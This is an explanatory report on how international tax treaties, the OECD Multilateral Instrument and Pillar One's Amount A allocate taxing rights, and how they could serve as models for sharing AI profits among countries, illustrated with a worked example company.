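# International tax treaties as models for sharing the gains from advanced AI among countries

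## How countries divide the right to tax, and what AI profits change

An international tax treaty is an agreement between countries on which of them may tax income linked to more than one of them. Thousands are in force. Most are between two countries, and most follow a template from either the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries, or the United Nations. These treaties matter for AI because they determine which governments can tax the companies that profit from it. If those profits go mainly to a few firms in a few countries, while the customers and displaced workers live everywhere, then who gains from AI will depend to a large extent on rules that negotiators wrote with factories and mines in mind.

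Proposals to change that outcome are a form of benefit sharing, which *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. Countries can share money, access to finished AI systems, or inputs to AI such as computing power. Taxation is a way to share money, and it has a practical advantage because governments already have offices with the legal power to collect from companies.

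The phrase "tax-avoidance treaty" has two meanings. In the older sense, it is a treaty meant to keep two countries from taxing the same profit twice. The model treaty that the OECD adopted in 1977 was of this kind, a convention "for the avoidance of double taxation". In the newer sense, it is an agreement meant to stop companies from underpaying tax by moving profit across borders. The current model has both aims. The title in the OECD's *Articles of the Model Convention* (2017) covers both the elimination of double taxation and the prevention of evasion and avoidance, and the preamble rules out relief that creates "opportunities for non-taxation or reduced taxation". From here on, this report uses the term only in the newer sense.

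### Residence, source and the permanent establishment

A country can tax income based on who earns it or where it arises. Under residence taxation, a country taxes its own companies, as when a carmaker's home country taxes the profit on cars sold abroad. Under source taxation, it taxes income that arises on its territory, as when a country with copper deposits taxes the foreign company that mines them. Both claims can be valid at once, in which case the company is taxed twice on the same profit. A treaty prevents this by assigning taxing rights, which are recognised entitlements to tax particular items of income. The United Nations (2014) describes its model treaty as a compromise between the two principles that gives more weight to source taxation than the OECD model does. Poorer countries tend to prefer this because they host foreign companies and buy foreign services far more often than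 they are home to a multinational.

Under Article 7 of the OECD model, only a company's home country may tax its business profit, unless the company has a permanent establishment in the other treaty country. That country may then tax only the profit attributable to the establishment. Article 5 defines a permanent establishment as a fixed place of business through which a company carries on its business, such as an office, a factory or a mine. A building site counts only if it lasts more than twelve months. A person who habitually concludes contracts for the company also creates a permanent establishment, unless that person is an independent agent. A warehouse or an information-gathering office usually does not count, so long as its work is preparatory or auxiliary. A software firm that rents an office in a foreign capital and sells from it therefore owes profit tax there, but a firm that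 sells the same software through a website usually owes none there.

This physical-presence rule dates from 1928, as Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026) note in *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. Physical presence was then a plausible proxy for taking part in a country's economy. It has become a worse one because the services that depend least on presence have grown fastest. By 2023, world imports of computer services were 5.4 times their 2005 level. A market country, where a company's customers are, often has little right to tax the income of an unrelated foreign firm that supplies it remotely. Hebous and colleagues expect the pressure on these rules to intensify as AI services make up more of trade.

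So far the pressure has not changed the core text. The OECD's (2025) update to its model changed only one article, Article 25, which deals with disputes between tax authorities. There is also no agreement that AI belongs on the agenda. *AI Not Ripe For Int'l Tax Discussions, US Official Says* (Moses, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a US official called it a mistake to widen the international talks on digital taxation to include AI.

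### Prices inside a company group

A multinational is usually a group of companies that trade with one another, and the prices they charge each other determine where the profit appears. Under the arm's-length principle, in Article 9 of the OECD model, they must use the prices that unrelated companies would. A chipmaker that sells a processor to outsiders for $30,000 may not charge its subsidiary $60,000 for it to reduce the subsidiary's profit. If it does, the tax authority in the subsidiary's country can add the missing profit back and tax it.

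That works tolerably well for processors, which have a market price, but badly for the exclusive rights to a leading AI model, which a developer has no reason to sell outside its group. Kasy (2025) notes in *Taxation and AI* that it is unclear where the "production" of AI takes place, and that a group can use fictitious prices for data and algorithms to move profit to wherever the tax rate is lowest. Much trade is open to this kind of pricing. Hebous and colleagues report that dealings within corporate groups made up 54% of US exports of digitally deliverable services in 2023, compared with 37% of all services exports.

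AI may also weaken the tests that tax authorities use when they have no market price. Collier and van Elzelingen (2026) observe in *AI and the Reliance on Decision-Making Tests in the Income Allocation Rules* that the existing rules put considerable emphasis on where a group carries out certain decision-making functions. If the managers who set a group's prices and investments work in Germany, a good share of the profit belongs in Germany, but if an AI system makes those choices, it is much less obvious which country should get the profit.

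Profit shifting means using these weaknesses to report profit in low-tax countries. In a typical arrangement, a group transfers its software rights to a subsidiary in a tax haven, and its other companies pay that subsidiary royalties large enough to wipe out their own taxable profit. Apple is the best-known case. Investigations by the US Senate in 2013 and the European Commission in 2016 found that its Irish subsidiaries had paid a rate as low as 0.005% on its European profits, and the European Union ordered it to pay Ireland €13 billion in back taxes, as DT Next's *Global tax reform is the key to a fair AI economy* recounts. Estimates of global profit shifting vary widely.

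### Residual profit and economic rent

Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep an investment or activity going. If investors would have paid for an AI model in return for $2 billion a year, and it earns $10 billion a year, $8 billion is rent. Economists favor taxing rent because the investment is still worth making after the tax.

No tax authority can observe rent directly, so tax proposals use residual profit as a stand-in. CERDI (2023), a French research centre for development economics, describes the calculation. Each company in a multinational group first receives a routine return, roughly a normal rate of return, which might be a fixed percentage of capital or sales. The group's profit above the sum of those returns is its residual profit. Pillar One, half of a deal that governments have negotiated on taxing large multinationals, sets the routine return at 10% of revenue.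 A company with $100 million of revenue and $30 million of profit therefore has $20 million of residual profit.

Beer, de Mooij and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Exploring Residual Profit Allocation* that residual profit is large and concentrated in relatively few multinationals. An earlier version (2020) also reports that those multinationals have their headquarters in few countries. This pattern predates the AI boom, and AI profits fit it closely. Hebous and Klemm (2026) argue in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?* that governments should tax such rents rather than AI itself, because people would bear the burden of an AI-specific tax anyway.

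Residual profit can differ from rent, however, and in AI the difference could be large. If a company loses money for five years and then earns a 30% margin, it immediately has residual profit, even though its investors may only be getting their money back. A formula that ignores the earlier losses would tax that recovery as if it were rent.

### Where the gains from AI appear

In late 2026 the most conspicuous AI profits are in chips. Nvidia earned net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion. If a routine return is roughly 10% of revenue, Nvidia's would be about $11.6 billion for the quarter, leaving more than $53 billion of after-tax residual profit.

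The companies that build models, by contrast, can make large losses. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. A tax on profit raises nothing from a company making such losses, and most tax systems let it deduct those losses from its profits in later years.

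The two results are connected, because model companies and their cloud suppliers spend heavily on computing, and part of that spending becomes Nvidia's profit. Nvidia sells directly to the firms that equip data centers, so a treaty that assigned the right to tax chip profit by place of direct sale would give it to the countries with data centers. Countries whose people only use the chatbots could tax very little of that profit.

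Part of the gain also shows up in share values. Investors pay today for profits they expect later, so shareholders can become much richer before a company has any taxable profit. Companies also pay shareholders directly. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders during the quarter through dividends and share buybacks, equal to 43% of its net income. The OECD model allows the shareholder's country to tax a cross-border dividend, and allows the paying company's country to tax it at up to 5% or 15%. Generally, only the country where the seller lives can tax gains on the sale of shares. A country with no AI companies and few AI shareholders can therefore collect little tax on either dividends or gains.

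Users gain too, from services that are free or cost less than the labour they replace. Economists count these savings as real income, but tax authorities do not see them. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, describes the resulting squeeze on public budgets. When AI displaces a worker, income moves from wages to profits, which most OECD countries tax less heavily. If the profits go to a company abroad, the worker's country loses the right to tax them. The paper simulates an average OECD country over ten years. Across six scenarios, tax revenue ranges from roughly flat to 15% lower, and the worst case reaches 28% when the cost of supporting displaced workers is included. The paper presents these figures as illustrations of the mechanism, not forecasts.

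### Compensation at home and abroad

*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) explains most fully why sharing the gains from advanced AI should call for an agreement between countries, when each government could look after its own people.

Korinek and Stiglitz start from the fact that better technology lets an economy produce more from the same inputs, so in principle everyone could be better off. But a competitive market does not guarantee this. If the technology makes employers want fewer workers at the old wage, wages fall, and the owners of capital may collect the whole gain plus what workers lose. They call such windfalls quasi-rents, because the winners did nothing to bring about the innovation. A government can tax part of a windfall with little damage to incentives and use the revenue to compensate the losers, so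 within one country it is possible for AI to leave nobody worse off.

AI may reduce demand for the cheap labour and raw materials that many developing countries sell abroad, which could leave a whole country worse off. Its government cannot tax the winners, who live elsewhere, and the winners' government answers to its own voters. For example, if a call center's foreign clients replace it with an AI service, the country that had the call center loses the wages and the taxes on them, while the clients' savings and the AI company's profit both arise abroad.

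Governments already transfer money to one another, but Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2021) describe these transfers as "voluntary and limited" in *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth*. For example, Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

The argument shows that compensation across borders needs some kind of agreement, but it gives much less reason to think that the winning countries would sign one. Korinek and Stiglitz appeal to those countries' self-interest, arguing that developing countries may turn against globalisation if they come to see it as a way of extracting rents from them. That worry probably would not persuade a finance ministry. They also acknowledge that even experts are very uncertain about how large AI's effects will be.

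Another objection is that no treaty is needed because cheap AI services will spread the gains by themselves. Dennis and colleagues, who favour some forms of benefit sharing, take this seriously. Software is easy to distribute, and most people can benefit from AI without building it. Users in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's freely available Llama 2 model hundreds of millions of times, and the price of access to leading models was falling. But about a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access. Moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, which was 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Those prices are from around the start of 2025, and the argument that AI services cost too much to spread the gains widely weakens as prices fall.

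A better reply is that the market supplies cheap access to AI but doesn't compensate people for its effects. A free AI tutor makes a student better off, but a former call-center worker with the same tutor still has no salary, and the government has no new revenue to help them.

The objection does raise an important point about the size of the rent. When competition pushes prices close to cost, users everywhere receive the gain and there is little rent for a treaty to divide. If a few companies can hold prices well above cost, the rent is large and less of the gain reaches users through the market. Both conditions seem to exist now in different parts of the industry. Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8% suggests a lot of rent in chips, while OpenAI's losses suggest that investors are, for now, paying for part of what users get.

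### A company with $60 billion of profit

An invented company illustrates the effect of the rules. It sells AI services worldwide and earns $60 billion of profit on $200 billion of revenue. Its 30% margin is lower than Nvidia's but far higher than that of an AI model developer in OpenAI's position. It reports $40 billion of the profit in its home country, H, and $20 billion in a tax haven, Z. Its customers are in H, in a rich country, R, in a lower-income country, L, and elsewhere.

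| Country | Sales to customers there | Profit reported there | Tax rate on company profit | Profit tax collected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H (home) | $100 billion | $40 billion | 21% | $8.4 billion |
| Z (haven) | none | $20 billion | 5% | $1.0 billion |
| R (rich market) | $60 billion | none | does not apply | none |
| L (lower-income market) | $10 billion | none | 25% | none |
| Elsewhere | $30 billion | none | does not apply | none |
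| Total | $200 billion | $60 billion | 15.7% on average | $9.4 billion |

L has 2% of the world's people and a tenth of the people who live in poorer countries. Its customers buy online from the group, which has no office, staff, agent or server in L. Suppose L has an ordinary tax treaty with the seller's country. The seller is not resident in L, so L has no claim under residence taxation. The seller has no permanent establishment in L either, so Article 7 reserves the profit for the other country. L therefore collects no profit tax on $10 billion of sales, even though its rate is 25%. L can still charge value-added tax on the sales, but its own consumers are likely to bear much of that.

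A small local presence would bring L little tax revenue. If the company opened a customer-support office in L at a cost of $1 million a year, and the office counted as a permanent establishment, L could tax only the profit that an independent support firm would make from the same work. With a markup of 10% on costs, that is $100,000 of profit and $25,000 of tax. The rest of the company's profit would be allocated elsewhere, because the arm's-length principle assigns it to where the valuable assets and large risks are.

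### Three things an agreement can do

Countries that want a different result can agree on a minimum tax rate, move taxing rights from one country to another, or transfer money after one of them has collected it. Real agreements sometimes combine these measures, but their effects on L are easier to see one at a time.

A minimum tax rate makes companies pay more, but it does not by itself share the gains among countries. Under a 15% minimum with no exemptions, the company's profit in Z would bear ten percentage points more tax, or $2 billion a year. Either Z collects that money by raising its own rate, or H collects it by taxing the parent company on the shortfall. L receives nothing, because a higher rate does not give it a right to tax profit that it could not tax before. A minimum rate can help a lower-income country indirectly if a multinational has a real business there and has been shifting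 the profit out, because havens become less attractive.

A treaty could instead move taxing rights, letting each market country tax the company's profit in proportion to sales. L could then tax 5% of the $60 billion profit, or $3 billion, which at 25% would raise $750 million. Another country would have to give up its right to tax that $3 billion. If it comes out of H's share, H loses $630 million in revenue and the company pays the other $120 million. If it comes out of Z's share, Z loses $150 million and the company pays the other $600 million. H's government will find the second version far easier to accept. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that a formula based only on sales may disadvantage developing countries, whose people have less to spend.

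A transfer leaves taxing rights unchanged. H, or the company itself, pays into a common fund, and the members agree on how to share it. If the fund held 1% of the company's profit, or $600 million, L's share would be $30 million if the money were split by sales, $12 million if split by population among all countries, and $60 million if split by population among poorer countries only. The members can allocate the money according to need, which they cannot do with a taxing right. But L would depend on the payers staying willing to pay, whereas a taxing right would let it tax the company directly.

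Later sections apply each model to this company as if no other model were in force, so their amounts for L are alternatives and cannot be added together.

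## Bilateral tax treaties and the convention that amended many of them at once

The League of Nations produced the first influential model tax treaties in 1928. Governments had raised income taxes steeply during the First World War, which made double taxation much more costly. The League's experts thought a single convention for all countries would be best, but concluded that national tax systems differed too much. They drafted bilateral models instead, with three versions for income and property taxes, and left each pair of governments to adapt one. Because of that decision, changing an international tax rule today can require amending thousands of treaties.

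Countries that exported capital and countries that imported it soon disagreed about what model treaties should say. A League of Nations draft from Mexico City in 1943 favoured the source country, and one from London in 1946 moved back towards the home country. The OECD's drafts, from 1963 onwards, followed the London approach. The United Nations published its own model in 1980 to give poorer countries a better starting point.

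The two models differ most clearly on royalties, which are payments for the use of a patent, a copyright or a secret process. Under Article 12 of each model, the recipient's country can tax royalties, but only the UN model also lets the source country tax them, up to a rate the two governments negotiate. The source country collects through a withholding tax, which the payer deducts from the payment and sends to its own government.

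Suppose $1 billion of the example company's $10 billion of sales in L is a licence fee, which a telecoms firm in L pays to copy the company's AI model, adapt it to local languages and sell access to it. If the owner of the rights is in H, and the treaty between L and H follows the OECD model, L collects nothing. Under a UN-style treaty with a 10% rate, L collects $100 million. H would normally credit that against its own tax, but only up to the tax it charges on the same income. At the company's 30% margin, the licence earns $300 million of profit, on which H charges $63 million. H therefore gives up $63 million and the company bears the other $37 million, so both have reason to prefer the OECD version.

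The OECD's commentary on its model tax convention treats a payment for software that the buyer merely uses as business profit rather than a royalty, although some governments dispute this. Under that treatment, most payments for AI are business profit, and a chatbot subscription would normally be one of them.

The UN model also gives source countries more right to tax business profit. A building site becomes a permanent establishment after six months instead of twelve, and a team of visiting staff can become one if it provides services for more than 183 days in a year. These rules help countries where foreign contractors work but don't cover a company that sells AI from abroad, which is one reason the UN has since added articles on service fees and digital services.

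### Routing a licence fee through a third country

A country that negotiates a good treaty with H can still lose tax revenue through its treaty with another country. Tax Justice Network (2017), a campaign group, describes treaty shopping as multinationals comparing countries' treaties and routing investments through whichever third country offers the best terms.

Suppose the rights to the model belong to the example company's subsidiary in the tax haven, Z. L has no treaty with Z, so L's full domestic withholding rate of 15% applies. If the telecoms firm paid the subsidiary directly, it would deduct $150 million for L's government, and the subsidiary would receive $850 million.

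L does have a treaty with a fourth country, C, which sets the tax rate on royalties at zero. The group therefore forms a company in C, which licenses the model from the subsidiary in Z and sublicenses it to the telecoms firm. The firm now pays its $1 billion to the company in C, and L cannot withhold any tax under the treaty. The company keeps $10 million and passes the other $990 million to Z as a royalty. C has no withholding tax on outgoing royalties, so it collects only its 25% tax on the $10 million margin, which comes to $2.5 million. L loses $150 million in withholding tax, although the model and the customer are the same as before.

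Real conduits work in much the same way. *Dutch Shell Companies and International Tax Planning* (Lejour, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2019) used Dutch shell companies' financial statements to trace where their income came from and where it went. Royalties came in from Ireland, Singapore and the United States, and their most important destination was Bermuda. Using statutory tax rates, the paper found that routing royalties through the Netherlands cut the tax on them substantially compared with paying them directly. It found no such saving on dividends or interest.

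Worldwide estimates mostly concern dividends. Van ’t Riet and Lejour (2017), in *Optimal Tax Routing*, treated the international tax system as a transport network and computed the cheapest path for bringing profit home, given company tax rates, withholding taxes, treaties and each country's relief for double taxation. In the published version, treaty shopping could reduce the tax on these dividends by about six percentage points on average, and the most important conduits were the UK, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. *Tax treaties and foreign direct investment*, which covers 70 countries, found a smaller average saving of 3.66 points. CPB (2015), a Dutch government research bureau, put the potential saving at around $75 billion a year. These figures assume that all companies take the cheapest route, so actual losses are probably lower.

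The losses also fall unevenly. In *Tax Treaty Shopping and Developing Countries* (2023), van 't Riet and Lejour found that developing countries were no more exposed than others on average, but that Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zambia could lose substantial withholding revenue. A government might accept such a loss if the treaty attracted investment. Beer and Loeprick studied 41 African economies between 1985 and 2015 and found that treaties with investment hubs tended to come with appreciable revenue losses, but found no associated increase in investment.

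### How two countries' choices become one amendment

L could ask C to renegotiate, but C earns fees and some tax from being a conduit, and the group could move to another country with a similar treaty. Governments needed a way to change many treaties together, so more than 100 jurisdictions negotiated a convention through the OECD and adopted it on 24 November 2016. The convention, which tax lawyers call the Multilateral Instrument, carries out the treaty changes from an OECD and G20 project against "base erosion and profit shifting" (BEPS). It entered into force in July 2018, according to the OECD's *BEPS Multilateral Instrument*. Freeman Law's *The OECD’s Multilateral Instrument (“MLI”)* explains that the convention applies alongside the older treaties and modifies how they operate.

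*The limited impact of the BEPS Multilateral Instrument*, from the International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD), explains how the matching works. L and C must both sign and ratify the convention, and each must list their treaty as one to amend. If L lists it but C does not, the treaty stays as it was. Once both have listed it, the compulsory minimum standard applies. An optional article takes effect only if both countries also choose it.

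The process can be slow. Argentina and Spain both signed the convention in June 2017. Spain ratified it in 2021 and Argentina in September 2025, and Baker McKenzie's *Argentina* (2025) includes Spain in its list of treaties. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Multilateral Convention to Implement Tax Treaty Related Measures* records that Spain gave notice only on 26 May 2026 that it had completed its domestic procedures for the Argentine treaty.

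The two main parts of the minimum standard address treaty abuse and disputes. Each amended treaty must include a statement against tax avoidance like the one in the OECD model's preamble, and a rule that denies benefits to abusive arrangements. A company that believes it faces tax that violates the treaty must have at least three years to bring its case, and the two tax authorities must try to resolve it together.

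A country departs from the convention by making a reservation, a formal statement that it will not apply a particular provision. The convention lists the permitted reservations. A country can reject most optional articles outright, but it can opt out of the minimum standard only in narrow cases, chiefly where a treaty already meets it. If C rejects an article, L cannot apply it against C either. After ratifying, a country may withdraw or narrow a reservation but cannot add a new one, so the treaties that the convention covers can only move closer to its full text over time. In 2023, for example, Finland withdrew a reservation on gains from shares in property-rich companies.

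### The principal purpose test

The main rule against the route through C is the principal purpose test. The test denies a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining the benefit was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement. The company can keep the benefit by showing that granting it would fit the object and purpose of the treaty provision.

L's tax authority would identify the benefit as the zero rate on royalties. The company in C has no engineers, bears no real risk and passes on 99% of what it receives, so the authority could reasonably conclude that the group put it there for the zero rate. The group could answer that C's treaty exists to encourage licensing by businesses in C, but this company barely operates as a business. L may then ignore the treaty rate and charge its domestic 15%, which recovers the $150 million.

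An arrangement can fail the convention's test even if it has a commercial purpose, so the rule is wider than ICTD's description, which covers only arrangements whose sole purpose is to save tax. But a company with a real business in C has a much better defence. If the group moved 200 engineers there to adapt the model for foreign markets, L might lose the case. L must also find the arrangement, which requires auditors who can trace a payment beyond the company that receives it.

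The test also only stops a company from using the wrong treaty, and does not improve the terms of the treaty that properly applies. If L had given H the OECD model's zero rate, the group could hold the rights in H, where it has its headquarters and engineers, and L would collect nothing even though the group had not abused any treaty.

### Who joined, and why the United States did not

By November 2025, 107 jurisdictions had signed the convention, according to the OECD's *Montenegro signs the multilateral BEPS Convention* (2025). It had modified more than 1,600 treaties, and about 400 more will change if every signatory ratifies. In May 2026, Montenegro became the 91st jurisdiction to ratify, according to KPMG's *OECD* (2026). China has ratified, but Italy, Türkiye and Colombia, which signed in 2017, still had no ratification date in the Dutch Treaty Database in mid-2026. There are more than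 3,000 bilateral tax treaties, according to *BEPS Action 15*, an article in the tax journal *Intertax*, so the convention has modified roughly half of them.

The United States never signed the convention. The usual explanation is that most American treaties already had a defence against treaty shopping that the government preferred, the limitation-on-benefits clause. This clause lists in detail the kinds of company that qualify for a treaty's benefits, so less depends on a tax official's judgement about the purpose of an arrangement. The convention offers only a simplified version of it. Joining would also have required the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, which in 2017 had not approved a tax treaty for several years.

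Bloomberg Tax's *OECD BEPS and the Multilateral Instrument* concludes that the convention does not yet directly affect multinationals based in the US. That is true of America's own treaties, but an American AI company that routes royalties through C would still face the principal purpose test, because the treaty between L and C would apply.

### Effects so far

*Multilateral tax treaty revision to combat tax avoidance* (Hohmann, Merlo and Riedel, 2025) examines which countries took up the convention and whether investment patterns changed afterwards. ICTD's summary of the research reports that investment through conduit countries "declined moderately at best", a result that held up under several statistical specifications. This is a much smaller effect than the OECD's head of tax, Pascal Saint-Amans, predicted on the day of the first signing, when he told the Financial Times that "treaty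 shopping will be killed".

The study also found that companies increased their real activity in conduit countries, as one would expect if they were trying to pass the new test. This may explain why every conduit country signed early and listed most of its treaties. Countries with weaker tax administrations were less likely to join, even though they had committed to the minimum standard.

The result deserves some caution because investment statistics record financial flows and can count the same money again in each country it passes through. They are also a poor guide to royalties, the payments that matter most in the AI example. The take-up figures date from June 2021, when many countries had not yet ratified the convention.

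The findings on the optional articles matter more for AI. Only 29 countries chose the rule against abusing permanent establishments in third countries, and it changed 141 treaties. The articles that widen the definition of a permanent establishment would move taxing rights towards source countries. Countries that import capital were significantly more likely to choose these articles than countries that export it, so the articles rarely took effect in treaties between the two groups. A government that would have refused the change in a bilateral negotiation could refuse it just as easily by not choosing the article.

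### What an AI treaty could copy

The method is worth copying. If 100 countries negotiated a new rule pair by pair, they could need 4,950 negotiations. A single convention needs one, after which each country submits a list of its choices. A government can also join before it is ready to accept every provision.

An AI treaty would have to put its main taxing right in the compulsory core, because the countries that stand to lose revenue would otherwise opt out. But compulsory terms can also deter countries from joining. ICTD notes that many developing countries were unwilling to join the convention while binding arbitration was compulsory. Negotiators made it optional, and by late 2025 only 34 jurisdictions had chosen it. A compulsory right to tax AI profit could likewise drive away the home countries of AI companies. The treaty would then be of little use to L, because H has to ratify it before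 L's treaty with H can change.

*A Global Treaty Override?*, a law journal article, suggests that a rule could also spread through a most-favoured-nation clause like those in investment treaties. A country that gave one partner better terms would have to give them to the others. This could easily hurt a source country. If the clause covered withholding rates, L would have to give H and every other partner with the clause the same zero rate it gave C.

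The Multilateral Instrument gives market countries no general right to tax remote sellers, so an AI treaty cannot borrow one from it. Its articles on permanent establishments deal with tricks such as splitting a building contract into short pieces, or having local staff negotiate sales that a foreign affiliate then approves as a formality. These articles still require the company to have a place or a person in the country. Even if L and all its partners had accepted every optional article, L would have no right to tax the example company's profit on the $9 billion that L's customers spend with it online.

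A convention of this kind could include such a right if governments agreed on one. In 2023 the Inclusive Framework, the group of 147 jurisdictions that negotiates these rules, adopted a second convention that also works through existing bilateral treaties. RegFollower (2026), a tax news service, reports that this convention is meant to ensure a minimum tax rate of 9% on certain kinds of cross-border income, and that Albania ratified it in May 2026.

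## Pillar One: taxing part of the largest companies' profit where they sell

In October 2023 the Inclusive Framework published the text of another convention, *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*. It would give L a right to tax part of a remote seller's profit, which the Multilateral Instrument cannot give it. The right applies to a slice of residual profit called Amount A, the main part of Pillar One. The convention would override any conflicting older tax treaty between the countries that joined.

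### Which companies would pay

The rules cover a company group if its annual revenue exceeds €20 billion and its pre-tax profit exceeds 10% of that revenue. They exclude extraction of natural resources, regulated financial services, defence and some mainly domestic businesses (OECD overview of the convention, 2023). After seven years the revenue threshold would fall to €10 billion, unless the member countries decided that the system had not worked.

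Nvidia would qualify easily. Its net income in the quarter that ended in October 2026 was 56% of its revenue. Even calculated from that after-tax figure, Amount A would be about $13 billion for the three months. Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta also pass both tests, although much of their profit still comes from older businesses such as software and advertising. OpenAI passes the revenue test but fails the profit test.

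A newcomer such as OpenAI would come under the rules only if its margin had been above 10% in at least two of the previous four years. Its net profit over five years, including the current one, must also exceed 10% of its revenue over that period. Suppose a company with steady revenue of $50 billion loses $20 billion a year for two years and then earns $20 billion a year. In its third profitable year, its five-year net profit is $20 billion, or 8% of revenue, so it is still exempt. It comes under the rules a year later, and it may then count earlier losses against its profit. These provisions partly address the worry that a tax on residual profit would hit investors who were only getting their money back. They also mean that L could wait years for a share of a successful developer's profit.

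The rules can apply to a profitable division on its own if its parent reports it as a separate segment and the segment passes both tests. An AI business would therefore not avoid the rules just by merging with a low-margin retailer.

### Tracing sales to users

The convention assigns revenue from a product, including most online services, to the country where the final customer uses it. Advertising revenue is assigned to the country where the viewer is, so L would be assigned some revenue from a free chatbot that showed ads to its residents, but none from one without ads. A country may tax its share of a company's profit once the company's sales there reach €1 million a year, or €250,000 if the country's economy is smaller than €40 billion.

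The convention assigns revenue from chips to the country where the final customer takes delivery of the product containing them, rather than to the first buyer's country. If Nvidia sells a processor to a server maker in Taiwan, which builds it into a server for a data center in Texas, the revenue belongs to the United States. People in L may use a chatbot that runs on that server, but this gives L no claim on Nvidia's profit.

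AI services that reach users through another company are harder to trace. Suppose a cloud provider in H resells the example company's model to customers in many countries. The example company may treat the reseller's location as the place of use only if it can reasonably conclude that the final customers are there. Otherwise it needs evidence of where they are. If it looks for evidence and finds none, it divides the revenue among countries by their share of world GDP. L has 2% of the world's people and below-average incomes, so its share of world GDP must be below 2%, although it accounts for 5% of the company's sales.

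Revenue from products built on top of a model is also hard to assign to a country. If a firm in H pays for access to the model and uses it to run a tutoring app for students in L, it isn't obvious whether the firm or the students count as the user. The revenue belongs to H if the firm is the user, but to L if the firm is closer to a reseller. The convention requires companies to classify a sale by its substance rather than its legal form, which leaves much open to dispute.

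A separate fallback rule covers sales to large corporate customers. If a German multinational buys AI assistants for all its staff and there is no record of where the staff work, the seller can divide the revenue among countries according to where German multinationals as a group have their employees. The rule applies to customers that pay the seller more than €100 million a year, or more than €20 million if they are among the seller's 200 largest customers.

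The OECD's overview presents one fallback rule as a benefit for poorer countries because it assigns them revenue that a company cannot trace. But under the treaty text, that rule applies only to physical goods sold by independent distributors, so it would not help L with AI services. Companies could also use the GDP method for most service revenue during an initial transition phase, even if they could trace it. If the example company did this for all its sales, L would collect less than $50 million a year, instead of the $125 million it would collect with tracing.

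### The formula applied to the example company

The example company has $200 billion of revenue, so its routine return is $20 billion and its residual profit is $40 billion. Amount A is 25% of the residual profit, or $10 billion. L accounts for 5% of sales, so it receives a tax base of $0.5 billion, which yields the $125 million at L's 25% tax rate.

Some market countries receive less than the formula gives them because they already tax part of the same residual profit. If a group's profit in a country is at least €50 million, the convention reduces that country's allocation by a percentage of the estimated profit above a normal return on staff and equipment. The percentage is 35% in most countries, 25% in poorer ones, and 90% where the group has little payroll or equipment compared with its sales.

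The normal return in H is at most $20 billion, even if all the company's staff and equipment are there, so at least $20 billion of the $40 billion profit is excess. The reduction is 35% of that excess, or at least $7 billion, which cancels the entire $5 billion that the formula gives H.

| Country | Share of sales | Formula allocation | Allocation after the reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H (home) | 50% | $5.0 billion | none |
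| R (rich market) | 30% | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| L (lower-income market) | 5% | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Elsewhere | 15% | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Total | 100% | $10.0 billion | $5.0 billion |

The $5 billion that H loses does not pass to the other countries, so only half of Amount A moves to new tax authorities.

Some country must then give up tax on that $5 billion, or the company would be taxed on it twice. Under the convention, relief comes first from the countries where profit is highest compared with the group's payroll and depreciation (the yearly cost of wear on its equipment). These are usually countries where a group holds software rights but employs few people. As long as Z has less than a sixth of the example company's payroll and depreciation, Z must provide all the relief. If Z credits the new tax only up to its own 5% rate, it loses $250 million and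 H loses nothing. Of the $125 million that L collects, $25 million replaces tax the company would have paid to Z, and the other $100 million is extra tax on the company.

If the company instead reported all $60 billion of its profit in H, L would still collect $125 million, but H would have to provide the relief, at a cost of $1.05 billion.

These figures leave out the convention's accounting adjustments to reported profit, losses from earlier years, and withholding taxes. If L took $100 million from the telecoms firm's licence fee under a UN-style treaty, the convention would convert that tax into an equivalent amount of profit and count it as already taxed by L. L's allocation could then shrink, although the rules soften this for poorer countries. In footnotes to the convention, Brazil, Colombia and India object to the treatment of withholding taxes and to the 90% reduction.

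### Who would gain

The OECD estimated in 2023 that Amount A would raise worldwide tax revenue by $17 billion to $32 billion a year. It predicts that developing countries would gain the most as a share of the company tax they already collect. This is plausible because multinationals report little residual profit in these countries, which would seldom have to provide relief. Rich countries with many customers would still gain more in dollars. In the example, R receives a tax base six times as large as L's.

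The Joint Committee on Taxation, which advises the US Congress, estimated that American multinationals would supply about 70% of the reassigned profit and that the US government would lose $1.4 billion in a single year, according to Tax Foundation's *Global Tax Agreement*.

Both revenue estimates predate most of the growth in AI profits. At the pace of its October 2026 quarter, Nvidia alone would add around $54 billion a year to the profit covered by Amount A. If a third of its chips went to data centers outside the United States, and the US government provided all the relief at 21%, the US would forgo about $3.8 billion a year in tax from Nvidia. The AI boom has made Amount A more valuable to other countries with data centers, but also more expensive for the United States, whose consent is needed most.

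### The American veto

At least 30 countries must ratify the convention before it enters into force, and they must be home to at least 60% of the companies it would initially cover. Close to half of those companies have American parents, so the other countries cannot reach 60% without the United States. The US Senate has to approve treaties, so it can block the convention.

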